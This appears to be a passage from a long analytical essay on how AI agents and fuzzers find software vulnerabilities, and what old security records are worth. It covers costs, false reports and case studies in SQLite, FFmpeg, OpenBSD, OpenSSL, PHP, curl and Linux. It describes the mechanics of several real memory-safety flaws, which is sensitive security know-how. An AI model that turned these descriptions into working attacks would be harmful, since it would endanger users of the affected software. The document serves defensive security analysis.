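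Their experiments also suggest that some of these searches had become nearly exhausted. When they started from the sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects had built up, LibFuzzer often stopped reaching new code soon after the start, so they had to discard those inputs to have something to measure. But a plateau is not always permanent. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, AFL's coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster partway through a three-month run, without any change to the tool.

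A fuzzer can also stop finding flaws because the remaining ones are out of its reach. To test a library, somebody has to write a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of it, and the fuzzer never runs code that no harness calls. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Its final used projects from OSS-Fuzz, and the number of harnesses varied widely between them. The networking library mongoose had one harness for 364,000 lines of code, while nDPI, which classifies network traffic, had 55 for 136,000. A single harness can reach a lot of code, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much gets tested. The organisers did not score five further challenges because they had no harnesses. In the model's terms, $T$ can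 still be zero for some of a program's code after years of fuzzing.

Other flaws lie behind checks that small changes to the input cannot pass. Zalewski's example is a program that compares part of a file with a 14-character password in a single step. If the message server compared all eight header bytes at once, a message with seven correct bytes would take the same path as one with none, and the fuzzer would again need hundreds of millions of years to pass the check. Database queries and web scripts cause a related problem, because a random edit usually breaks the grammar and the program rejects the input before processing it further.

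People have partly got around these checks. AFL's users can give it a dictionary of keywords, which it can combine into valid statements in languages such as SQL. In DARPA's contest, six of the seven finalists used language models to write seeds for their fuzzers, and three also used them to write grammars or programs that generate inputs. So some of what people might call AI vulnerability discovery is fuzzing with better inputs.

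Coverage feedback can also fail to guide a fuzzer towards a flaw. AFL tracks how often an input repeats a step but treats all counts of 128 or more alike, so an input that repeats a step 60,000 times scores no better than one that repeats it 200 times. This may partly explain why fuzzers missed a 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported, which takes 65,536 slices in a single video frame to trigger.

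Fuzzing also misses many flaws because they never trigger an oracle. Miller and colleagues did not check whether the programs that kept running gave the right output. A sanitizer adds memory errors to the failures a fuzzer can detect, but it does not detect that a server lets one user delete another's mail. A tester can write a check for this, but has to think of it first. A long fuzzing record is therefore good evidence about memory errors in the code the harnesses reach, but hardly any evidence about logic errors.

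### Will AI search follow the same course?

When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did. Defenders then made fuzzers part of their routine, and projects like OSS-Fuzz now help secure important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models, too, to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use them to repair code before releasing it. They also warn that attackers may gain first and that the transition "may be tumultuous".

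Fuzzing is a precedent for a new search method that finds flaws in trusted code and later makes that code safer. But defenders had some advantages with fuzzing that they may not have with AI. AFL was free, Google was willing to pay for the machines, and the tool changed slowly enough for defenders to find most of the flaws it could expose. Böhme and Falk's result, which heavily favours the defender, applies only when the attacker has the same fuzzer. Fuzzers did improve, with new sanitizers, more harnesses and cleverer mutations, but 24 years passed between Miller's report and AFL, and about three more between AFL and OSS-Fuzz.

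Language models change much faster. In the test on the thousand or so OSS-Fuzz repositories, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). The earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month after it published a post about finding vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6.

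These figures come from the company that makes the models, and from one run per entry point. They don't show that the newer model finds different flaws. It produced a little over twice as many crashes, but the same search run twice as fast might do that too, and a speedup of that size would leave old security records with most of their value. The ten crashes at level 5 are harder to explain by speed, but they may reflect skill at exploiting a flaw more than skill at finding one.

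Even so, the difference matters for a defender who relies on the previous model. Suppose maintainers had fixed everything Opus 4.6 found in this test. Even if Mythos Preview found all the same flaws, more than 300 of its crashes would remain, and it would need no more runs to find them. An attacker with the same fuzzer as the defender can find more flaws only by multiplying the number of machines, but one who uses AI models may find more just by waiting for the next release.

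AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from a company that searches for vulnerabilities with AI, takes the argument further by claiming that each new capability exposes more flaws that were previously too hard to find. It points out that fuzzing never exhausted the flaws in OpenSSL, where a decade of continuous automated analysis kept finding more. AISLE has a commercial interest in a supply of flaws that doesn't run out. The OpenSSL example is also weaker than it looks, because developers kept adding code during that decade and some of the flaws found may have been new. But the argument requires only enough flaws for the next few models to find, and AISLE accepts that the total is finite.

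Defenders now have a head start that they lacked with AFL, which anyone could download. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could start repairing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. How much that helps depends on whether maintainers can repair the flaws before attackers have a model as good. They may have only months to do so, rather than the years they had with fuzzing.

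## How AI agents search code for vulnerabilities

An AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities makes far fewer tries than a fuzzer, but chooses each one for a reason.

### Anthropic's set-up of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues published the set-up they used with Mythos Preview, and it is simple enough to illustrate with the invented message server. They first put the source code and a working copy of the program in an isolated container.

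Next, the researchers ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. The file that reads incoming messages in the message server would also get a 5. They then start agents on the highest-rated files and work down the list.

Each agent focuses on one file, though its container holds the whole program. Without this division, hundreds of agents with identical instructions would tend to report the same bug. The division also lets many agents work at once.

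The agent on the message-reading file would see that the code copies the number of bytes stated in the message, and would look for a line that rejects lengths above 64. Finding none, it would send a 65-byte message and check the result. If the server kept running normally, the agent might add code that prints the contents of memory, or pause the program with a debugger to inspect it. Finally, the agent either states that it found no bug or writes a report with an input that triggers the bug and steps to reproduce it.

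A fresh agent running the same model then reads the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting". This step is meant to drop bugs that are technically valid but affect perhaps one user in a million. The fresh agent has not followed the first agent's reasoning, so it may notice mistakes the first one missed. But because both agents run the same model, they may misread the code in the same way. The filter can also discard a real flaw. Human specialists check the most severe of the remaining reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

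Ranking the files saves money but has a similar drawback. If the researchers stop after the files rated 3, the files rated 1 and 2 remain unsearched, so a clean result is not evidence that those files are free of vulnerabilities.

An older experiment shows how much it helps a model to be able to run the program. Meta had tested language models by showing them the source code of small programs with planted memory errors and asking for an input that would crash each program, with no room to reason first. On one group of these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, gave the same model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run short scripts, in a system they called Naptime. The model then scored 0.71 with one attempt at each test and 1.00 with ten. They had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one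 attempt, but this proved inefficient, so they ran many separate attempts instead.

### Starting from a known flaw or from a fuzzer

Agents can also start from a known flaw. Programmers often repeat a mistake, and a fix may cover only one copy of it. Looking for the other copies is called variant analysis, and attackers have long done it by hand. In 2024, Google Project Zero used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, for variant analysis of the database engine SQLite. The team collected recent changes to the program, dropped the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and edited lines of each remaining change, asking it to look for related problems that were still in the code.

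In the run that succeeded, the agent first tried a test that came with the change, but the test failed because it needed a missing extension. The agent then looked for a built-in feature to use instead, wrote a database query around it, and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was pursuing. The bug was only loosely related to the original change, which is also common when people do variant analysis. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

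OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a variant analysis system, built with the security company Trail of Bits, that extracts the pattern behind each published vulnerability and searches other programs for it. Other agents reject duplicates and likely false alarms, and engineers check the rest. A program's long list of repaired flaws gives such a system many places to start. The system should be best at finding flaws that resemble known ones, so variant analysis alone is unlikely to expose wholly new kinds of flaw.

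A model can also direct a fuzzer. Trail of Bits' engineers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points, several versions of each program and new seeds. The system then used coverage feedback to decide where to extend the search. The fuzzer still makes the huge number of tries, while the model lets it reach code that had no harness and gives it better inputs. The work took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that it would have taken people at least several weeks. OpenAI reports hundreds of security issues from the whole project, but it is unclear how many came from the lab because the project also used several other methods.

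### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. For memory errors, an oracle such as AddressSanitizer catches nearly all of these false reports. The agent has to supply an input, and AddressSanitizer stops the program if that input causes a memory error, so nobody has to trust the agent's explanation. When Carlini and colleagues tested the earlier model Opus 4.6, they sent 112 reports to Firefox's developers, all of which turned out to be real bugs.

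An oracle checks only a narrow condition, such as whether the program crashed. In some of Meta's test programs, an unusual character set off a built-in check that halted the program, so the models could get credit for a crash without finding the planted memory error. After Glazunov and Brand removed that check, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Even a real memory error can be harmless. Suppose the message server's programmer fixes the server by adding the length check to the function that receives messages, which then calls a second function to do the copying. An agent that tests the copying function alone with a length of 65 will still get an error from AddressSanitizer, but no user's message can cause that error.

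Severity is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 vulnerability reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level of the model's in 98%. Carlini and colleagues use this result to estimate how many of their thousands of unreviewed findings are severe, which assumes the 198 are typical. The figures do not measure how many flaws the agents missed.

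Logic errors have no comparable oracle. Suppose an agent reports that any user of a message server can delete any message. Running the server can confirm that the deletion works, but not that it should be forbidden. If the server is a shared noticeboard, its developers might have intended it. Carlini and colleagues say that their model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, but accept that they cannot validate logic errors nearly as well as memory errors.

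In May 2026, the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, received a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from someone who had scanned its code with Mythos Preview. Stenberg (2026), who founded curl, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he thinks AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

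Testers can build a partial oracle for logic errors by comparing two programs that follow the same protocol. The programs should usually respond alike to the same input, so a difference suggests that one of them is wrong. Writing the code needed to run them side by side used to be the obstacle, but OpenAI's models wrote it for Trail of Bits in days. The comparison still can't show which program is at fault. It also misses any mistake that both contain, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

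### What reading adds to the search

A message server that compares all eight header bytes at once defeats a fuzzer, but an agent can read the correct bytes in the source code and put them in its first message. An agent can also find rare numbers that a fuzzer would miss. For example, if a program stores a count in a field that can hold only 65,536 different values, an agent can work out which count will cause an error and build an input that reaches it.

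Agents can also use text that doesn't affect how a program runs, such as comments. Stenberg says that AI tools can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does. They can also check code for platforms where curl's developers can't run their other analysers, and they draw on knowledge of the other libraries that curl uses. Google's team similarly found that Big Sleep's model seemed to have a better knowledge of SQLite than they did.

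A good human reviewer does all of this too, but does not have time to do it for every file, including the dull ones. Some of the agents' success may therefore come more from thoroughness than from insight.

Fuzzers still have an advantage when finding a flaw takes more luck than understanding. An agent that tries thirty well-chosen inputs can miss an odd combination that a fuzzer would hit among a billion inputs, which is one reason to use both.

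### How to read the cost of a find

Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure is misleading on its own because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

If a run costs $c$ and finds a given flaw with probability $p$, the expected cost of finding it is

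$$\frac{c}{p}$$

If each run costs $20 and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, finding it costs $2,000 on average, even though the successful run itself costs only $20. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 runs, or $6,000.

The OpenBSD search produced several dozen other findings. If there were forty, the average cost was about $500 each, a fair price for a finding of any kind. But the old flaw was the most serious, so a buyer who wanted one flaw that severe would have paid the full $20,000. A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. These figures exclude the cost of contractors to check the reports and maintainers to repair the code.

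The price of a find in one search also doesn't predict the price in the next. As searchers remove the easy flaws, $p$ falls for those that remain and each find costs more. Before Mythos scanned curl, other AI tools had prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in it within about eight to ten months. Mythos found only one vulnerability partly because of that earlier work, so the result is weak evidence that Mythos is no better than the other tools.

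### False reports in 2025 and 2026

For about a year and a half, maintainers knew AI more for inventing flaws than for finding them. More than 15% of the security reports that curl received used to describe real vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that this share began to fall in the second half of 2024 and dropped below 5% in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) describes about a fifth of the reports from the first half of 2025 as AI slop. Such reports took almost no effort to send, but a maintainer could need a long time to show that one was wrong. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

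The reports improved within weeks. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem from March onward and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, although almost all reporters now used AI. The number of reports had roughly doubled since 2025. The end of the payments may have helped, but it cannot explain the same trend in more than two dozen other projects, whose maintainers described it to Stenberg. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, also described a sudden switch from slop to good reports in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better models are the most likely common cause. Agents that test their guesses before reporting them may also have contributed, but reporters rarely tell curl which tools they used.

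Good reports still contain many false claims about security. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which explains some of the rejections. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

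Anthropic's own figures also depend on the distinction between candidates and confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers at Anthropic and outside firms had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% valid. Because they had examined fewer than 8% of all candidates, and only ones the model rated as most serious, their result doesn't justify treating 90% of the 23,019 as valid, let alone as vulnerabilities.

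### Source code, recall and luck

Most published finds are in open-source software, where agents can read the source code and the models have probably seen much of it in training. Carlini and colleagues have also searched closed-source programs, which are released only as machine code. They had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code, then gave agents both the reconstruction and the original program to test against. They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, but none of these flaws had public fixes in April 2026, so outsiders could not check the claim. A reconstruction also lacks the programmers' comments, so agents have fewer clues to what the code should do.

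The share of flaws an agent finds is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that works out a project's security goals and then checks each change to the code against them, without fuzzing. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of the flaws in a set of prepared projects, but people already knew about those flaws or had planted them. A model's training data may include known flaws, and Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview cite published attacks when they gave it old Linux flaws to exploit. The share of flaws an agent finds in a prepared set is therefore a poor guide to how many undiscovered flaws it would find.

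Results also vary from run to run. On the corrected version of Meta's harder tests, GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime solved 32% with one attempt, 51% with ten and 55% with twenty. If every attempt at every test had a 32% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved about 98%. The model therefore solved some tests readily and others almost never, and more attempts helped little with the hard ones. The models and programs were much simpler than those of 2026, but the same pattern will appear wherever some flaws are much harder to find than others. A single scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that even the same model would find nothing if run again. A flaw that the model finds in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of being missed in one run and about a 3% chance of being missed in all of ten runs.

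This variation is compatible with another complaint from maintainers, that many people now report the same flaws. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Most were sound, but people using similar tools kept sending duplicates. If a hundred people each scan a program once, about thirty will report a flaw that turns up in 30% of runs, but probably none will find a flaw that turns up in one run in a thousand. Maintainers who run the common tools repeatedly can remove the flaws that most users of those tools would find, but an attacker who pays for thousands of runs may still find the rare ones.

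## Old flaws found in SQLite, FFmpeg, OpenBSD and OpenSSL

The best-known flaws that AI has found in trusted software differ in age, in why earlier searchers missed them and in how much harm they could do. Maintainers have fixed all the flaws described here, at least in the versions they still support.

### SQLite

SQLite is a small database engine that runs on phones and inside browsers and many other programs. Zalewski's fuzzer, AFL, was good at finding bugs in it in 2015. By 2024, after years of fuzzing, Google Project Zero's team thought AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite.

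The flaw that Google's agent Big Sleep found that autumn was in how one SQLite function handled column numbers. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for a built-in row identifier. The function did not allow for the −1. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in a short list, so it wrote to memory before the start of the list. Test builds of SQLite contain a check that halts the program at that point. The builds that users run omit the check, and the team thought the error was probably exploitable there.

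Most of the earlier fuzzing had never run the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the extension that contains it, and a second harness used an older version of the function, which did not have the flaw. The team checked that the seeds contained the necessary keywords and ran AFL for 150 processor-hours on a build that contained the flaw, but AFL missed it. Code coverage was a poor guide, and AFL could have found the flaw quickly only from a seed very close to the query that causes the crash.

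The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. But the flaw was in new code that SQLite's developers had not yet put into an official release, and they fixed the flaw on the day they received the report. The find is therefore little evidence against the security record of SQLite's released versions.

A second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, was critical and had been known only to attackers, according to Walker (2025) in *A summer of security*. Google's intelligence staff had seen signs that somebody was preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. They passed their few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Google would not say what the clues were.

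Attackers were using this flaw, or close to using it, while it was still missing from public records, as was the case with the private exploits that RAND studied. Its discovery by Big Sleep is weak evidence that AI systems find what people can't, because the attackers had found it first and Big Sleep started with a hint.

### FFmpeg

Nearly every major service that handles video uses FFmpeg to decode it. Fuzzing has been a large part of FFmpeg's testing, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it.

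The 16-year-old flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges of a block, the decoder sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. It looks this up in a table of each block's slice number.

Each table entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. The decoder starts by filling the table with 65,535, to mean that no slice owns the position yet. The slice counter, however, has 32 bits and no upper limit. If a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, the same value that marks a position with no slice. The decoder then treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as part of the current slice and writes outside its memory.

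Carlini and colleagues trace the mistake to the code that introduced H.264 in 2003, and say that a reorganisation in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary use didn't trigger the flaw. Anthropic said that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Coverage records that a line ran, but not which values it handled, so five million runs with small slice numbers give little evidence about how the line handles large ones.

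Carlini and colleagues see the discovery as a sign that language models differ qualitatively from earlier searchers, but the difference could also be one of patience. Anyone who compared the size of the table's entries with the size of the counter would have seen the problem, but people may never have had a reason to compare them. The flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

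### OpenBSD

The flaw in OpenBSD is in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver reports which bytes have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has allowed receivers to report separate ranges of bytes, so that the sender has to resend only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, called holes, and updates it with each report.

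The code contains two errors that look harmless. The first is that it checks whether the end of a reported range is plausible but doesn't check the start. This usually makes no difference, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10. The second occurs when one report closes the only hole on the list and also reveals a new one. The code then tries to attach the new hole to the one it has just deleted, and the machine crashes. This crash seems impossible to trigger, because the range would have to start no later than the hole and also after the highest byte reported so far.

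The byte numbers have 32 bits and wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the code compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are close together, as real ones always are. When they are about 2^31 apart, which is half of all possible values, the subtraction can overflow and give the wrong sign. The code doesn't check the start of the range, so an attacker can place it that far from the real numbers. The code then concludes that the range starts both before the hole and after the highest reported byte, which would otherwise be impossible.

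A reviewer who noticed either error could have shown that it did no harm by itself. OpenBSD's file-by-file audit began in 1996, two years before this code existed, though the developers have continued to review code since. A fuzzer would have had to set up a connection with exactly one hole before a strange starting number could do any damage.

The OpenBSD flaw let anyone who could reach a machine over TCP crash it repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues say such attacks could bring down corporate networks. The flaw did not let an attacker read data or take control of the machine.

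### OpenSSL

When AISLE described its first finds in OpenSSL, only four OpenSSL flaws had received 2025 CVE numbers, and AISLE had found three of them. On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities at once. AISLE says its AI analyser found all twelve. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits each of them to AISLE's staff, one jointly with a researcher from another company, but does not mention AI. The OpenSSL Foundation's technical chief confirmed that AISLE had reported them, but AISLE is the only source for how much of the work the AI did.

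In the most serious of the twelve, OpenSSL copied one field of an encrypted message into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, a mistake like the one in the message server. An attacker needed no key to trigger the error, which could crash a program and might let the attacker run code. Such a simple mistake may have lasted because few people looked at this part of OpenSSL, which handles things like secure email but not ordinary web connections. In February, an engineer at another company reported that the code for a related type of message was also affected, according to OpenSSL's updated advisory.

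The serious flaws were in newer code, although AISLE stresses the age of the flaws, some of which date back to 1998. The table divides the twelve by OpenSSL's severity ratings and by whether they were already in version 1.1.1 (2018) or only in version 3.0 (2021) and later.

| Severity | Already in 1.1.1 | Only in 3.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 7 | 3 |

This is what one would expect if years of scrutiny had already removed the worst flaws from the old code, but the evidence is thin. Even if age made no difference, the two most serious flaws would both fall in the newer group about 15% of the time. Several of the old flaws also need unusual conditions. Three of them involve files that normally hold private keys, and programs rarely accept such files from strangers.

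In April 2026, OpenSSL fixed seven more vulnerabilities, five of them found by AISLE, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which AISLE also claims 13 of the 14 flaws with 2025 numbers. That share depends on how hard everyone else was looking, which nobody recorded. If AISLE had been the only serious searcher that year, it would have accounted for nearly all the flaws found, even with a mediocre tool.

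### PHP

The most serious case is PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP's core. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). In the first, PHP runs out of memory during a request and can leave half-finished internal data that it later treats as complete. The second is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. After a fatal error, PHP could still point to released memory, and a later request could then read or corrupt that memory.

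A stranger could use the flaws to take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Wikipedia took some services offline until it had repaired its systems. The risk depended on a site's set-up. A Russian news report, *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026), says the PHP team considered servers that run PHP through the mod_php module the most dangerous case.

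The PHP flaws had existed for decades and, unlike the others, were partly known. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying bug since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. In July 2026, it asked the security company Calif to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools. Twelve days after the audit began, a Calif researcher using the model GPT-5.6 Sol found an exploitable vulnerability. OpenAI's researchers reached the same result later that day, and the company Wiz independently found a second flaw. Wiz said that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

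People had therefore found the bug but underestimated what an attacker could do with it. Tom's Hardware notes that one could argue the flaws were effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. This argument assumes that no attacker had privately worked out the same steps, which the public record can't show. Even if the argument is right, PHP's record depended on the limits of the people attacking it, and stopped being a good guide to its security once those limits no longer applied.

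### Did the older records hold up?

Apart from PHP, these cases can also support a more favourable view of old records. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing just under $20,000, found no flaw worse than a remote crash, whereas the same model took full control of a FreeBSD machine over the network. The FFmpeg flaw was hard to exploit, and the old OpenSSL flaws were all rated Low severity. Perhaps decades of work had removed most of the flaws that could do serious harm.

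But a thousand runs is a fairly short test. If each run counts as one unit of failure-free running, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an attacker with the same model and another $20,000 a one in two chance of finding a worse flaw. With nine times that budget, the chance rises to nine in ten. The true chances may be lower, because the formula leaves out everything else people know about OpenBSD, including its unusually strict defences, or higher if the attacker has a better model.

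Later searches found more flaws. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a 23-year-old use-after-free in OpenBSD's kernel, in a feature that lets programs on the same machine coordinate their work, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's runs had either missed it or found it and judged it less serious than the remote crash. In August, AISLE announced six high and critical flaws in FFmpeg, including a memory error with a severity score of 9.8 and another that was 19 years old. AISLE has a commercial reason to stress severity, but anyone who judged FFmpeg by the flaw Anthropic chose to describe in April would have been too confident in its security.

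The May 2026 scan of curl with Mythos Preview covered 178,000 lines of code and found one low-severity vulnerability and no memory errors that threatened security. The model found nothing in the most heavily used parts, where the scan's report had described a find as unlikely. A few weeks later, Stenberg replied to people who attributed the result to thorough testing by others. He said it was no accident and came from decades of careful work, but added that curl still had security problems.

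AISLE reported six more flaws in curl in June, including the oldest in the project's history. In September, it announced another six and said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had not found any of them before it did. That month, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner reported a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. Curl's maintainers rated the flaw High, which they had done only twice since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg expects that an attack would usually just cause a crash, because running code requires many conditions to hold at once.

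By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to May. Some of these may be in new code, since curl's developers make about ten changes a day, and more people are now searching. Even so, one scan with a strong model was a poor predictor of what other searchers would find over the next six months.

Only 14 of the 81 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Curl's long history of fuzzing may have protected it against memory errors but done little about logic errors. According to Stenberg, AI tools had not reported a new kind of vulnerability in curl by May, only new examples of familiar kinds. His observation doesn't show whether the tools find the familiar kinds in the same proportions as people do.

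### Searches that found nothing

AI laboratories and security companies announce the flaws they find but seldom list the programs they searched without finding any. This makes it hard to tell from these cases how often a program with a long security record turns out to have flaws.

If one laboratory finds serious flaws in 10 of the 12 old programs it searches, and another finds serious flaws in 10 of 1,000, both could publish the same ten stories. Someone who relies on a similar program would want to know whether the chance of a serious find is 83% or 1%, but couldn't learn that from the stories.

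The known numbers are incomplete. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview caused no crash at more than 90% of about 7,000 entry points, but it had only one run at each. Google Project Zero gave Big Sleep "a number of" recent changes to SQLite but didn't state how many. Curl's May scan is unusual because the maintainer published the full report, including the areas where the model found nothing.

The missing figures could make old records look either worse or better than they are. When laboratories announce only their successes, failures of old records look more common than they are. But laboratories often pick famous, well-tested programs because a find there attracts attention, and programs with fewer maintainers may well be in worse shape. Many finds also can't be disclosed yet. In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found did not yet have a fix, so Carlini and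 colleagues could describe only a few of them.

A single confirmed example is enough to show that AI systems found serious flaws in some long-tested programs, so none of this affects that claim. It does affect any estimate of how likely a search is to succeed against another program, such as a particular isolation layer. To support such an estimate, laboratories would have to publish each target with the model, the number of runs, the cost and the result, including when they found nothing.

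A laboratory could commit to a list of target programs in advance without exposing unrepaired ones to attack. Carlini and colleagues publish cryptographic fingerprints of various undisclosed reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a report's contents but lets anyone check later that the report existed. A laboratory could publish a fingerprint of its target list before it starts searching, then release the list once maintainers have repaired the flaws. This would prevent it from quietly omitting the programs in which it found nothing.

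## Repeated AI scans of the Linux kernel

Several AI models searched the Linux kernel one after another between 2025 and late 2026. These searches are the closest thing to a controlled test of what a stronger model finds after a weaker one, but only a loose one, because developers changed the kernel between searches and the people running the searches changed their budgets and probably their methods as well as their models.

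### One flaw and a hundred runs per model

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes the smallest and best-controlled comparison. In 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that lets a Linux machine share files over a network. He used some flaws he had already found there to test OpenAI's new model o3. He gave the model the source code but no tools, so it could read the code but couldn't run it to check a guess.

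One known flaw was in code that handles logins through a system called Kerberos. According to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 of 100, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0 of 100.

Suppose a maintainer had only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it a hundred times without finding the flaw. That would be fair evidence about that model, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give even odds of another hundred clean runs. But o3 would find the flaw in 12 or 13 runs on average, and the chance of it missing the flaw in a hundred runs would be about 1 in 4,000. The maintainer's clean record would therefore give almost no assurance against an attacker using o3.

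The gap between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less certain. If the two models were equally good at finding this flaw, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about a fifth of the time. The test also covers a single flaw that a person had already found, so it can't show how the models compare on flaws that people miss.

Heelan then gave o3 a larger piece of ksmbd, about 12,000 lines covering all the commands that a client can send. This time o3 found a flaw that was new to him. The server can handle several connections at once, and when one logged off, the server freed an object in memory that another connection might still be using. Programmers often prevent this with a reference count, a tally of how many parts of the program are still using an object, and free the memory only when the count reaches zero, but this object had no such count.

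The result is a use-after-free that occurs only if the second connection accesses the object at the wrong moment. A fuzzer could send both commands many times without hitting that moment, but a reader can notice that nothing in the code prevents that access. Reading alone also produces false alarms. Heelan warned that o3 is "not infallible" and had to check its reports himself.

### From Claude's finds to OpenAI's counts

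Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find more flaws in the kernel. One was 23 years old and had gone undetected through about nine years of continuous fuzzing by syzbot. But syzbot may never have tested the faulty code properly if its descriptions of system calls left that code out. In April, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, with Carlini as first author, said that the model had also found kernel flaws and combined some of them to give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

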